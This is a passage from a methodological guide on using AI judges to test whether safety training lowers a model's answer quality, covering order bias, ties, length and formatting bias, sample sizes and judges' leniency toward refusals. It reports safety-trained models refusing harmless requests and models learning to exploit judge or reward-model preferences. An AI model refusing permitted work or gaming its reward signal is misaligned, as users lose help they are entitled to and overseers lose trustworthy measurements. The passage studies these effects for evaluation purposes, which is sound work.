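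### Why a random order is not enough

The usual remedy is to choose the order at random for each prompt. Each model then comes first about half the time, and two equally good models average a 50% win rate. But verdicts decided by answer order carry no information about quality, so a real loss in quality still looks smaller than it is.

A simple model shows by how much. It has the same form as one that García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, use for people comparing two sights or sounds. Let d be the quality gap between answer A and answer B, and b the judge's bias towards the first position, both measured against the noise in the judge's comparisons. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function, the judge prefers A with probability:

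- Φ(d + b) when A comes first
- Φ(d − b) when A comes second

With a random order, A's expected win rate is the average of the two:

w = ½ × [Φ(d + b) + Φ(d − b)]

When d is small, each term changes by about d × φ(b), where φ is the normal density, the slope of Φ. Since Φ(b) + Φ(−b) = 1, the average becomes:

w ≈ ½ + d × φ(b)

A judge without position bias would give ½ + d × φ(0). The share of the shift that survives is therefore:

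φ(b) ÷ φ(0) = exp(−b²/2)

With b = 1, the judge picks the first of two equally good answers 84% of the time, and the win rate averaged over both orders moves only 61% as far from 50% as it would under an unbiased judge. If the safety-trained model would win 45% of comparisons under an unbiased judge, it wins 81% under this judge when its answer comes first and 13% when it comes second. The average is 47%, so the model appears to be 3 points below 50% instead of 5.

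| b | First answer chosen, equal pairs | Flip rate, equal pairs | Share of the shift that survives | A win rate of 45% appears as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 62% | 24% | 96% | 45.2% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 38% | 88% | 45.6% |
| 0.7 | 76% | 52% | 78% | 46.1% |
| 1.0 | 84% | 68% | 61% | 47.0% |
| 1.5 | 93% | 87% | 32% | 48.4% |
| 2.0 | 98% | 95% | 14% | 49.3% |

Assuming the judge would repeat its verdict if it saw the same order again, flip rates of 24% to 53% for similar summaries correspond to losing roughly 5% to 25% of the shift. The judge's other mistakes reduce the shift further.

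The direction of b doesn't matter because b is squared. A judge that leans towards the first answer on half the prompts (b = 1) and towards the second on the rest (b = −1) chooses each position equally often overall, but still loses 39% of the shift. GPT-OSS-120b came close to this balance in one of the two layouts, choosing the summary shown first both times on 11% of pairs and the one shown second both times on 12%. Its overall rate of choosing the first position would have suggested almost no bias, even though its preferred summary changed with the order on nearly a quarter of the pairs.

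García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana object to pooling the two orders for this reason, and recommend analysing each separately. Under the simple model, a developer can then undo the shrinkage by converting the two win rates to normal scores and averaging them. Win rates of 81% and 13% correspond to scores of about 0.87 and −1.13, which average −0.13, or a win rate of 45%. The correction relies on b being the same for every prompt, which is rarely true, so it works better as a check on the main result than as a replacement for it.

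### Three ways to use the two orders

Zheng and colleagues described two remedies. The "aggressive" one assigns positions at random, and the "conservative" one judges each pair in both orders and declares a winner only if the verdicts agree. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) uses the conservative rule, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. *LaoBench* (2025), a test of models in the Lao language, instead averages the scores from the two orders.

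Suppose a judge compares two models' answers to 1,000 prompts, sees each pair in both orders, and may declare ties. The verdicts below are invented, but the shares of agreement, reversal and ties are close to those GPT-5-mini produced when Zarei and colleagues let it call two summaries equal.

| Safety-trained answer first | Safety-trained answer second | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Win | Win | 200 |
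| Loss | Loss | 280 |
| Tie | Tie | 130 |
| Win | Loss | 105 |
| Loss | Win | 25 |
| Win | Tie | 85 |
| Tie | Win | 25 |
| Tie | Loss | 115 |
| Loss | Tie | 35 |

The safety-trained model's win rate is 52.5% when its answer comes first and 37.5% when it comes second. A developer who always used one order could report either a small improvement or a serious loss. The other designs give these results:

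| Design | Judge calls | Win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random order | 1,000 | 45.0% on average | 1.35 points |
| Both orders, averaged | 2,000 | 45.0% | 1.16 points |
| Both orders, conflicts counted as ties | 2,000 | 46.0% | 1.09 points |

Counting conflicts as ties moves the result one point closer to 50%. The whole difference comes from the 260 prompts where the judge declared a tie in only one order. Averaging scores a win and a tie as 0.75, and a loss and a tie as 0.25. The conservative rule scores both as 0.5, so the result no longer reflects that losses outnumbered wins 150 to 110 on these prompts. When the judge picks a different winner in each order, both methods give half a win, so they would produce the same win rate if the judge never declared ties.

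A one-point difference between the two rules can change the conclusion. With 10,000 prompts in the same proportions and a 5-point margin, the model passes if its 90% interval lies above 45%. The interval would start at 45.4% under the conservative rule, so the model would pass. Under the average, the model would score exactly 45%, with an interval starting at 44.4%, so it would fail. The conservative rule is cautious when a developer wants to show that one model is better, but it makes it easier to pass a test of whether a model is no worse.

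Some researchers discard the conflicting pairs, as *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) does. Here that would leave 610 prompts and a win rate of 43.4%, with a standard error of 1.8 points. The 390 discarded prompts are mostly those that were hard for the judge to decide, so the win rate would no longer represent the full set of prompts the developer chose.

None of these rules can recover a difference that the judge missed. Shaik and colleagues used pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong, and their judges changed their verdicts on 31% to 50% of the pairs when the answer order was swapped. On those pairs, the verdict from the original order was right only 47% to 51% of the time, compared with 60% to 69% on the others. Counting the changed verdicts as ties would have recorded "no difference" on at least three in ten pairs, even though every pair contained a wrong answer.

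Averaging both orders is the best default, because it keeps all the verdicts and gives a flip rate. The standard error should be calculated from the 1,000 averaged scores, which gives 1.16 points. Treating the 2,000 verdicts as independent would understate it at 0.96. If judging is the main expense and new prompts are easy to get, the developer could instead judge 2,000 prompts once each, with the two answers in random order. That would bring the standard error down to about 0.96 points for the same number of calls, but the developer would also need to judge a smaller sample in both orders to estimate the flip rate.

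### Half a win, no vote or a forced choice

A developer can count a tie as half a win, drop it, or forbid the judge to declare one. Half a win is the usual approximation, according to *CoArena* (2026), a system for rating AI agents, which notes that a rating model can instead estimate the tendency to tie separately. Suppose 1,000 comparisons give 280 wins, 320 losses and 400 ties, and the margin is 5 points:

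| Treatment of ties | Win rate | Standard error | Lower end of 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a win each | 48.0% | 1.22 points | 46.0% | Pass |
| Dropped | 46.7% | 2.04 points | 43.3% | Fail |
| Forbidden, if the judge then guesses evenly | 48.0% on average | 1.58 points | 45.4% | Pass |

Dropping the ties increases both the distance from 50% and the standard error by nearly the same proportion. An ordinary test for a difference therefore barely changes, with the result about 1.6 standard errors below 50% either way. A non-inferiority test is affected more because its margin stays at 5 points while the distance and the standard error grow.

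Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, compared ways of counting ties in human votes from Chatbot Arena. Among the closer comparisons, the measured distance from 50% was 13.3 points with ties dropped, 10.5 with ties counted as half a vote and 9.3 with every tie counted against the same model. Detecting the difference took 186, 300 and 385 votes respectively. These vote counts are based only on the distance, so they ignore the lower variance of half votes, and the 186 excludes the ties people would cast while those votes were being collected. Counting ties as half a vote therefore requires fewer extra votes than the figures suggest.

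A better reason to count ties as half is that the loss a given margin permits then doesn't depend on the tie rate. A 5-point margin allows one ruined answer in ten, however often the judge ties on the undamaged ones. If the judge ties on 40% of the undamaged pairs and the developer drops those ties, the same margin allows only about one in 16. When ties are dropped, changing the judge's instructions could change the tie rate and therefore the permitted loss. A developer who prefers to drop ties therefore has to set the margin for a win rate that excludes them.

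Counting each tie as half a win still helps a worse model pass if the judge ties too often. Forbidding ties prevents that, but the forced verdicts may be informative or may only reflect the order of the answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that GPT-5 gave equal scores to about 67% of pairs when it scored answers separately from 0 to 100. When it compared answers directly, it nearly always picked an answer even though it could declare a tie, and its choices contained information that the scores had hidden. Zarei and colleagues think that judges forced to choose between similar summaries choose by position.

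However, allowing ties raised their judges' flip rate in six of eight settings, because many verdicts now changed between a preference and a tie. In one layout, GPT-5-mini's flip rate rose from 27% to 39%, although reversals from one answer to the other fell to 13%. DeepSeek-V3.1 declared a tie on only one of 1,200 pairs in that layout, but its flip rate rose from 53% to 70%, apparently because the new instruction strengthened its preference for the first position.

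When judges assessed each criterion separately, having them also write an analysis before the verdict and allowing ties cut the flip rate by 44% to 65%. But the judges then named the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and declared a tie both times on 51% to 67%. Zarei and colleagues had no human labels, so they could not tell whether those ties were correct.

### "Equally good" and "cannot tell"

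An AI judge may declare a tie because two answers are equally good or because it fails to detect a difference. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, separated these cases with 100 pairs in which both answers reached the correct conclusion but one left out or weakened a necessary step. Both human annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. The judges' instructions ranged from a plain request for a preference to strict orders to ignore citations and presentation.

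When told to put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called 42% of the pairs ties and DeepSeek V4-Flash called 33% ties, compared with 9% for the humans. GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer 100% of the time with the plain request but only 2% of the time under the strictest instruction, when it called almost all the rest ties. A model that had dropped a step from every answer would have scored about 49% under that instruction. Zhao and colleagues meant the strictest instruction as a stress test, but the correctness-first one resembles what developers write to reduce bias. The judges could still tell right answers from wrong ones under these instructions, so a control with obvious errors would not have exposed the problem.

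Tie rates also vary too much between judges to measure whether two systems are equal in quality. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), the small model Mistral-7B declared ties in up to 92% of comparisons with one style of prompt, but this tendency reversed when the prompt included examples. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 declared ties in only 4.25% of the single-turn Arena comparisons and missed many of the ties that people had reported.

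Easy prompts produce ties too. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three sets of public votes in which 30% to 40% of comparisons were draws. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, but hardly more likely when the two models had similar ratings. Lee found a stronger link between ties and closeness, with a typical tie rate of 11% across all pairs of models and 21% across close ones. The findings may differ because Lee measured closeness from the votes between each pair, while Tang and colleagues used overall ratings. Either way, a developer could raise the tie rate by adding easy questions without changing either model.

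People sometimes call a tie because both answers failed. In the votes studied by *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), 18.7% were ties and another 17.0% rated both answers as bad. *CoArena* scores "both unacceptable" as a tie but keeps it as a separate label. This also makes sense after safety training, because if the baseline model already failed on a prompt, the safety-trained model had little quality to lose there, and a tie doesn't show whether it kept the baseline's good answers. The judge can therefore choose between "equally good", "both bad" and "cannot tell", with each counted as half a win and reported separately. The "equally good" label can be trusted only if the judge rarely uses it on pairs where one answer is known to be worse.

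Unreadable verdicts also need their own count. *LaoBench* asks the judge once more and, if that fails, records a tie, which favours neither model but still pulls the win rate towards 50%.

### What to report

For the 1,000 prompts judged in both orders, the report would give:

- the win rate, 45.0%, with each tie counted as half and the two orders averaged
- the win rate by order, 52.5% with the safety-trained answer first and 37.5% with it second
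- the flip rate, 39%, made up of 13% reversals and 26% changes between a preference and a tie
- the tie rate, 26% of all verdicts, and 13% of prompts tied in both orders
- the share of prompts with the same winner in both orders, 48%
- the number of unreadable verdicts, and how many verdicts changed when the judge saw the same order again

Developers should also report the flip rate and tie rate separately for each kind of prompt. Zarei and colleagues' most consistent method still had a median flip rate of 43% when judges compared how informative the summaries were, compared with 4% for fluency. An overall figure would not have shown that the judges were less consistent about content, where a developer most needs them to notice a loss.

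## Check whether length, style or refusals hide a loss

The judge errors considered so far mostly favour neither model, but others favour one of them. Suppose the safety-trained model's true win rate is 46%, a loss of 4 points. If its answers now use headings and bullet points, and the judge's bias towards this formatting adds 4 points, the measured win rate will average 50%.

Random errors by the judge shrink the measured loss but leave some of it detectable. The table gives 95% intervals, with no ties, for a judge whose random errors halve the measured loss and for a judge that adds the 4-point bonus.

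| Prompts | Random errors halve the loss | A style bonus cancels the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 44.9% to 51.1% | 46.9% to 53.1% |
| 10,000 | 47.0% to 49.0% | 49.0% to 51.0% |
| 100,000 | 47.7% to 48.3% | 49.7% to 50.3% |

By 10,000 prompts, the first judge's results show that the model is worse, though they understate the difference. The second judge's results will still show parity no matter how many prompts the developer adds.

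The earlier checks miss this kind of error. Swapping the order of the answers does not help, because each answer keeps its formatting. Comparing the baseline model with itself does not reveal the bonus, because both sets of answers have the same style. Controls with an inserted error do not reveal it either, because the error does not change the style.

### How safety training changes the form of answers

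Safety training can make answers longer or shorter. Yoon and colleagues compared four open models with versions stripped of their safeguards. In English, Gemma-3-27B's answers were typically about 40% longer than those of its stripped version, and Qwen2.5-72B's were about 23% longer. Llama-3.3-70B's were nearly the same length, and Qwen3-32B's were about 20% shorter.

*Aligner* (2024), which uses a second model to correct the first one's answers, also changed their length. The corrections made GPT-4's answers 61% longer on average and Llama-2-70B-Chat's 26% shorter. GPT-4 often refused to answer directly, and the corrections could add information about the risks.

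Safety training can also change the form of refusals. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a model trained to explain its refusals wrote much longer ones than a model trained on a fixed refusal. The judge in that experiment scored harmfulness against a written policy, and it tended to score longer refusals as slightly more harmful (a correlation of 0.21 across 998 refusals). A judge of helpfulness might score them differently.

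Sometimes a change in the form of a response is itself an improvement. When Yuan and colleagues replaced flat refusals with partial answers and safe alternatives, the new responses did better in both human and automated evaluations. Correcting that comparison for every effect of length and tone would have removed some of the real gain.

### How much judges care about length and formatting

Zheng and colleagues defined verbosity bias as favouring longer answers even when they are less clear or accurate than shorter ones. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) shows how much length can affect win rates on AlpacaEval, a public test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with a fixed set of its own answers. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to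 be as detailed as possible. Some of that difference may reflect quality, since a concise answer can leave out something useful.

Recent studies differ on whether AI judges still favor longer answers. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length with the verdict for their 21 judges on MT-Bench, and no correlation exceeded 0.011. They concluded that verbosity bias is now small, at least under the one set of judging instructions they used. Zarei and colleagues calculated nearly the same statistic for news summaries and got about 0.25. The longer summary won 74% of the time, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120b were judges in both studies, so improvements in newer judges cannot fully explain the different results, which must depend partly on the task or the instructions.

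A plain correlation also mixes the judge's bias with differences in answer quality. If the longer answers in a test happen to be worse, a judge biased toward length can show no correlation. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) avoided this with 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so an unbiased judge should have declared a tie. A second set of pairs gave the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the notation chatbots use for headings, bold type and lists. Each score is the share of pairs on which the judge chose the longer or formatted answer, minus the share on which it chose the other.

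| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, the last two length scores are within sampling error of zero. All five of these judges had a negligible length correlation in Norman and colleagues' data, so that correlation is a poor guide to results for a particular pair of models.

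Four of the five judges favored markdown more strongly than length, a preference people hardly shared. On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of +0.76 means that the formatted version has a win rate of 88%, or 38 points above parity. If safety training made a model switch to markdown on one prompt in ten and changed nothing else, the model's win rate with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge would rise by 3.8 points, which would hide almost all of the 4-point loss in the opening example.

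Tone seems to matter less. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges score answers from 1 to 10 before and after edits that did not change the facts. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, a few extra explanatory phrases raised the score by about 0.16 points on average, and an unfavourable change of tone lowered it by 0.07. Across all seven judges and all kinds of edit, unfavourable changes lowered scores much more than favourable ones raised them, so a surface change can also make an undamaged model look worse.

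An AI judge might exaggerate the loss in quality when safety training teaches a model to add caveats. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI judges marked answers down for expressing uncertainty and humans did not.

### Adjusting for length

Dubois and colleagues proposed a statistical correction, and it works in two steps. The first is to fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

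log-odds of a win = model term + b × tanh(length difference ÷ its standard deviation) + prompt term

The model term compares the quality of the two models' answers, apart from length. The length difference is positive when the tested model's answer is longer, and b is how strongly the judge responds to that difference. The tanh function levels off, so the first hundred extra words count for more than the fifth hundred. The prompt term accounts for some prompts being harder than others. Dubois and colleagues estimated it from more than 120 models on a leaderboard. A developer with only two models could leave it out or use the prompt's category instead.

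The second step is to set the length difference to zero and calculate the win rate the regression predicts. If the model term is −0.16 and the length term is typically +0.16, the two cancel and the raw win rate is about 50%. With the length term removed, the log-odds are −0.16 and the adjusted win rate is 46%.

On AlpacaEval, the correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and the one from human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement fell just short of statistical significance. The correction is incomplete, because in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) one small model's adjusted win rate still moved between 23% and 29% when the instructions about length changed.

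A more serious problem is that adjusting for length can hide a loss in quality when the change in length is part of the damage. Suppose safety training turns 10% of answers into one-line refusals of harmless requests, which lose every comparison, and leaves the rest unchanged. The unchanged answers win half the time, so the raw win rate is 45%. But because the refusals are much shorter, the regression attributes their losses to length and predicts a win rate of about 50% for answers of equal length.

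Dubois and colleagues found this weakness when they tried to cheat their own measure. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the comparison answer and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, appropriately low for a model that hardly answers, but the adjusted rate was 25.9%. They then added a penalty that makes the regression attribute poor results to the model term before length. This lowered the adjusted rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

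Adjusting for length can also remove a real gain. Longer answers often contain more information, and *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes an analysis in which they won mainly for that reason. AlpacaEval originally did not correct for length because people showed a similar preference for longer answers.

The raw win rate includes everything that safety training did to the answers, while the adjusted one estimates how the models would compare if their answers were the same length, which users will never experience. The raw figure should normally have to clear the margin, with the adjusted figure as a warning. If the raw win rate is 50% and the adjusted one is 46%, somebody has to read a sample of the longer answers and decide whether the extra words are worth having.

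### Refusals that judges forgive

An AI judge may rate a refusal higher than the person who asked the question does. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) tested this with 49,938 pairs of answers from single-prompt conversations in Chatbot Arena. A classifier, trained on 3,500 answers that Pasch had labelled by hand, sorted the answers into five types with about 88% accuracy. In an ethical refusal, the model declines because the request may be harmful or inappropriate, while in a technical refusal it declines because it lacks some ability, such as access to live data. Ethical and technical disclaimers mention the same kinds of concern but still give at least part of an answer, and the fifth type is an ordinary answer. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B then judged the pairs that users had already voted on.

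Users gave ethical refusals a win 8% of the time, a loss 51% of the time and a tie 41% of the time. GPT-4o gave them a win 31% of the time, a loss 50% and a tie 19%. Counting each tie as half a win gives these win rates:

| Evaluator | Ordinary answers | Ethical refusals | Technical refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 51.5% | 28.5% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 40.5% | 34.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 51.5% | 34.5% | 28.5% |

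If safety training turned 10% of ordinary answers into ethical refusals, and those refusals won as often as the ones in Pasch's data, the win rate among users would fall by 10% of 23 points, or 2.3 points. With GPT-4o as the judge, it would fall by 1.0 point, less than half as much, and with Llama as the judge, by 1.7 points.

The AI judges were more lenient than users only toward refusals on ethical grounds. GPT-4o treated technical refusals almost exactly as users did, and Llama was harsher than users. Answer length does not explain the leniency, which remained when Pasch ran regressions that controlled for length, how closely the answer matched the prompt, and the same features of the opposing answer. In these regressions, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of an outright win by 32 percentage points with users, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. A technical refusal lowered it by 20 points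 with users, 20 with GPT-4o and 29 with Llama.

In the same regressions, an answer one standard deviation longer than average was about 11 points more likely to win with users and 6 points more likely with GPT-4o, so length helped less with the judge than with users. Ethical disclaimers made an answer 6 points less likely to win with users, 5 with GPT-4o and 11 with Llama. In the experiment that *Faithful or Fabricated?* cites, by contrast, people did not mark down expressions of uncertainty.

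Pasch could not assign refusals at random. The prompts that led to ethical refusals differed from other prompts, and the model was presumably right to refuse some of them. The opposing model may often have refused too, which would help to explain why users called 41% of these comparisons ties. In a comparison before and after safety training, users would compare each new refusal with an answer from the baseline model. The loss in users' judgments would then probably be closer to the 5 points lost by ruining one answer in ten than to 2.3 points.

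Pasch does not say whether the users or the judges were right. A refusal that annoys the person asking may still protect a child or keep a company within the law, and a judge that rates it highly may be working as its developers intended. The judge's preference is much harder to defend when the request is harmless, because nobody benefits from the refusal.

Both judges are 2024 models, and there seems to be no replication with newer ones. The kind of refusal they rated leniently is still common. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified 3,200 responses and found that most of the models it tested give ethical reasons for their refusals. A developer can measure a current judge's leniency by having it compare a few hundred of the baseline model's good answers to harmless requests with refusals of the same requests. Each refusal that wins or ties is an error by the judge.

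### Judges that favour their own style

Judges may prefer their own answers or those of a related model, a tendency called self-preference or self-enhancement bias. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10 percentage points higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25 points higher. But both also favoured some other models, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and there was too little data to tell whether the bias was real.

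Later results are mixed too. In a small test by Dubois and colleagues, Mistral Large's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 32.7% when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge and 45.5% when Mistral judged itself. But Mistral also gave other models higher win rates than GPT-4 Turbo did, raising Claude 3 Opus from 40.4% to 47.5% and GPT-3.5 from 19.3% to 28.9%. Most of its apparent self-preference may therefore come from a tendency to score every model closer to 50%. Claude 3 Opus looked more partial to itself, raising its own win rate by 3 points and lowering the other models'. Soumik found that judges differed in which model families they preferred and did not consistently prefer their own. Zarei and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120b both to write summaries and to judge them, and found no overall self-preference compared with the other judges.

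A judge's general preference for a model family should cancel out in a before-and-after comparison, because both models belong to that family. The comparison can still be biased if safety training has moved the model's answers closer to the way the judge answers. This is most likely when the judge is the developer's current model and has already had similar safety training. It may then score a new caveat or a polite refusal as the right way to answer.

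*Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) recommends using a judge from a different model family when comparing models from different companies, and lists its own use of a related judge as a limitation. The advice also applies to safety training, but judges from different families can share preferences. In Soumik's test, the four judges that strongly preferred markdown came from Google, Anthropic and Meta.

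### When the judge helped to train the model

The bias is harder to avoid if the judge, or a closely related model, supplied the rewards during training. The trained model will have learned to write whatever the judge rewards, including anything it rewards by mistake, and the judge will then count that as an improvement.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a judge's score for an answer is the sum of the answer's true quality and the judge's taste, which are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. Among answers that score 2 points above average, quality accounts for an average of 1 point and taste for the other. If training teaches the model to write answers like these, the original judge's scores will rise by 2 points on average, while those of a judge with unrelated tastes will rise by 1. If safety training also removes 2 points of quality, the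 original judge's average score will not change, and the unrelated judge's will fall by 1.

Reward models, which are trained to score answers during reinforcement learning, can be biased toward long or short answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. The oldest design, DeBERTa, picked the correct solution 84% of the time when that solution was wordy but only 50% when it was concise. The other four were more accurate when the correct solution was concise. One based on Llama was right 81% of the time in that case and 56% when the correct solution was wordy. A model trained with either kind of reward could learn to write longer or shorter answers even when the change doesn't improve them.

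When Dubois and colleagues adjusted AlpacaEval's leaderboard for length, the models that fell furthest were open ones trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses a model of people's preferences to set the rewards. This is consistent with the models having learned to exploit a preference for longer answers, although the leaderboard cannot establish the cause. Pasch warns that judges used in training pass on their biases, as do Xu and colleagues, but none of them trained a model to test this.

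The developer should therefore find out which models wrote, filtered or scored the safety-training data, and choose a judge that is neither one of them nor derived from one. If every capable judge available had some part in the training, the developer has to rely more on measures that don't need a judge.

### Checks to run

Before looking at the win rate, the developer should calculate each model's refusal rate, its median answer length, and the shares of its answers that contain markdown and that contain a caveat. If none of these differs much between the models, the biases in this section should have little effect on the judge's verdicts. If one does, the developer can test whether that difference is hiding a loss of quality.

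Evaluators should then count refusals separately. The table shows an invented comparison on 1,000 harmless prompts, with a judge about as lenient as GPT-4o was in Pasch's data.

| Baseline model | Safety-trained model | Prompts | Judge's win rate | Win rate if an answer always beats a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | Answered | 880 | 50% | 50% |
| Answered | Refused | 60 | 40% | 0% |
| Refused | Answered | 10 | 60% | 100% |
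| Refused | Refused | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| All prompts | | 1,000 | 49.5% | 47.5% |

The judge's overall figure is close to even, but the safety-trained model refused 60 harmless requests that the baseline model answered. Reporting only the 880 prompts that both models answered would leave out these refusals, so that row should always appear with the other three.

A language model can count refusals if its instructions are narrow enough. *PowerBench* (2026) told its judge to check whether each answer completed the task and to ignore the tone. The judge agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. But a second judge put the refusal rate about 4 percentage points lower on the same 2,880 responses, so the developer should use the same judge for both models and have a person read the borderline cases.

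The judge may also refuse to assess some pairs. *JudgeSense* (2026) found that one judge declined a quarter of the items in one task, while another declined none. Judges will tend to decline sensitive prompts, where safety training has the most effect. If a judge declines 40 of 1,000 pairs and the model's win rate on the rest is 49%, its win rate on all 1,000 could be between 47.0% (if it would have lost all 40) and 51.0% (if it would have won them all). The report should give that range.

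To check the effect of length, the developer can repeat the calculation on pairs of answers with similar lengths, using only prompts that both models answered. Yoon and colleagues had found that safety training reduced quality more for users of other languages than for English speakers. They then kept only the pairs in which neither answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, which left 66% of them. With only these pairs, the gap fell from 19.3 to 13.3 points for Gemma and from 10.9 to 8.0 for Qwen2.5. Length, or the information that came with it, could therefore explain about 30% of the gap but not the rest. As with the refusals, the pairs left out may be the ones where the model changed most.

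Another way to check whether length hides a loss is to make both models write answers of the same length. Asking for a word count is not enough. When Zarei and colleagues did this, between 7% and 60% of first drafts came within 10% of the requested count, depending on the model. They then had a program count the words and send each draft back to the model until it fit. After this, the longer summary won 57% of comparisons instead of 74%. The method is useful for diagnosis, but it tests answers that users would not normally see.

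The most direct check is to measure the style bonus. The developer has another model rewrite the baseline model's answers in the style of the safety-trained model, without changing the content, and asks the judge to compare the rewritten answers with the originals. If the rewritten answers win 54% of the time, the bonus is about 4 points. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) used automatic rewriting of this kind in *Justice or Prejudice?* to test judges for several biases, and they stress that the edits must preserve the meaning. A person should therefore compare a sample of the rewrites with the originals.

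Subtracting the bonus from the main result gives a rough corrected figure that is less precise than the main result. If each comparison has 1,000 prompts and no ties, each result has a standard error of about 1.58 points, and the corrected figure has a standard error of about 2.2 points. A measured win rate of 50% with a 4-point bonus becomes 46%, with a 90% interval from about 42% to 50%, so the model no longer passes a test with a 5-point margin.

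## Work out how many prompts are needed

A non-inferiority test with too few prompts will often fail a model whose quality did not drop. With 200 prompts, a 5-point margin and ties on 20% of prompts, such a model would pass a little less than half the time. This chance of passing is called the test's power. Developers usually aim for 80% power, and they can calculate beforehand how many prompts that takes.

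### The formula

The calculation starts with v, the variance of the score on one prompt, where a win scores 1, a tie ½ and a loss 0. If the models are about equally good and a share t of the comparisons are ties, the remaining scores each differ from the average by ½:

v = (1 − t) × (½)² = (1 − t) ÷ 4

With 20% ties, v is 0.20. The standard error of the win rate over n prompts is √(v ÷ n).

To pass, the observed win rate has to be at least 1.645 standard errors above the line at 50% − m. If the true loss is d, the observed win rate averages 50% − d, and 80% of the time it falls no more than 0.84 standard errors below that average. The test therefore has 80% power when the distance between the line and the average equals the sum of the two:

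m − d = (1.645 + 0.84) × √(v ÷ n)

n = 6.18 × v ÷ (m − d)²

The table gives the result with 20% ties.

| Situation | 5-point margin | 2-point margin | 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No true loss | 495 | 3,090 | 12,370 |
| True loss of half a point | 610 | 5,500 | 49,500 |
| True loss of 1 point | 775 | 12,370 | No number is enough |
| No true loss, judge shows 60% of any shift | 1,370 | 8,590 | 34,350 |
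| Equivalence test, no true loss | 685 | 4,280 | 17,100 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed, and so does a true loss of half the margin. A developer who expects safety training to reduce quality slightly should plan for that loss, because the first row applies only if there is no loss.

The fourth row covers a judge whose mistakes shrink every difference to 60% of its real size. To rule out a true loss of 5 points, the developer has to rule out a measured loss of 3, which takes about 2.8 times as many prompts (1 ÷ 0.6²).

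An equivalence test needs more prompts because it has to show that the win rate is above one limit and below another. For both one-sided tests to pass 80% of the time, each can fail only 10% of the time, so 1.28 replaces 0.84 in the formula. A developer who requires several measures to pass needs more power on each for the same reason. For an undamaged model to have an 80% chance of passing seven independent tests, each test needs about 97% power, which takes roughly twice as many prompts per measure as 80% power.

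The developer can estimate v from a pilot of about 100 prompts, or from the control that compares the baseline model with itself. The test needs more prompts when there are fewer ties, and with no ties it needs 618 instead of 495.

### The smallest difference a comparison can detect

If the number of prompts is already fixed, the developer can turn the calculation round and find the minimum detectable effect. This is the smallest true difference that an ordinary two-sided test would find significant 80% of the time:

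minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error

For the 200-prompt example that ended at 49%, the smallest drop the test is likely to detect is about 9.5 points. Safety training could have ruined nearly one answer in five before the test became likely to detect the damage. With 1,000 prompts and 20% ties, the smallest drop it is likely to detect is about 4 points.

Detecting a large effect takes fewer prompts than detecting a small one. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether models favour their own medical answers, calculated that about 114 observations would give 90% power to detect a win rate of 65%. The same calculation for a win rate of 55% gives about 1,050.

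### The Resolution Blind Spot audit

In one published case, a team acted on a comparison that was too small. In *The Resolution Blind Spot*, Zhang and Fan (2026) audited a project to adapt Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to teaching computer science in Chinese. The training was unrelated to safety. The team trained the model in rounds, each building on an earlier one, and deployed one of the resulting versions. The team later trained a new version from the original model, using larger batches and adding material that another model had checked for accuracy.

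An AI judge, deepseek-flash, compared responses from the new version and the production version on 144 open-ended prompts, seeing each pair in both orders. On 22 prompts, it declared a tie or changed its verdict when the order was reversed. Each version won 61 of the other 122 prompts, and the team discarded the new version.

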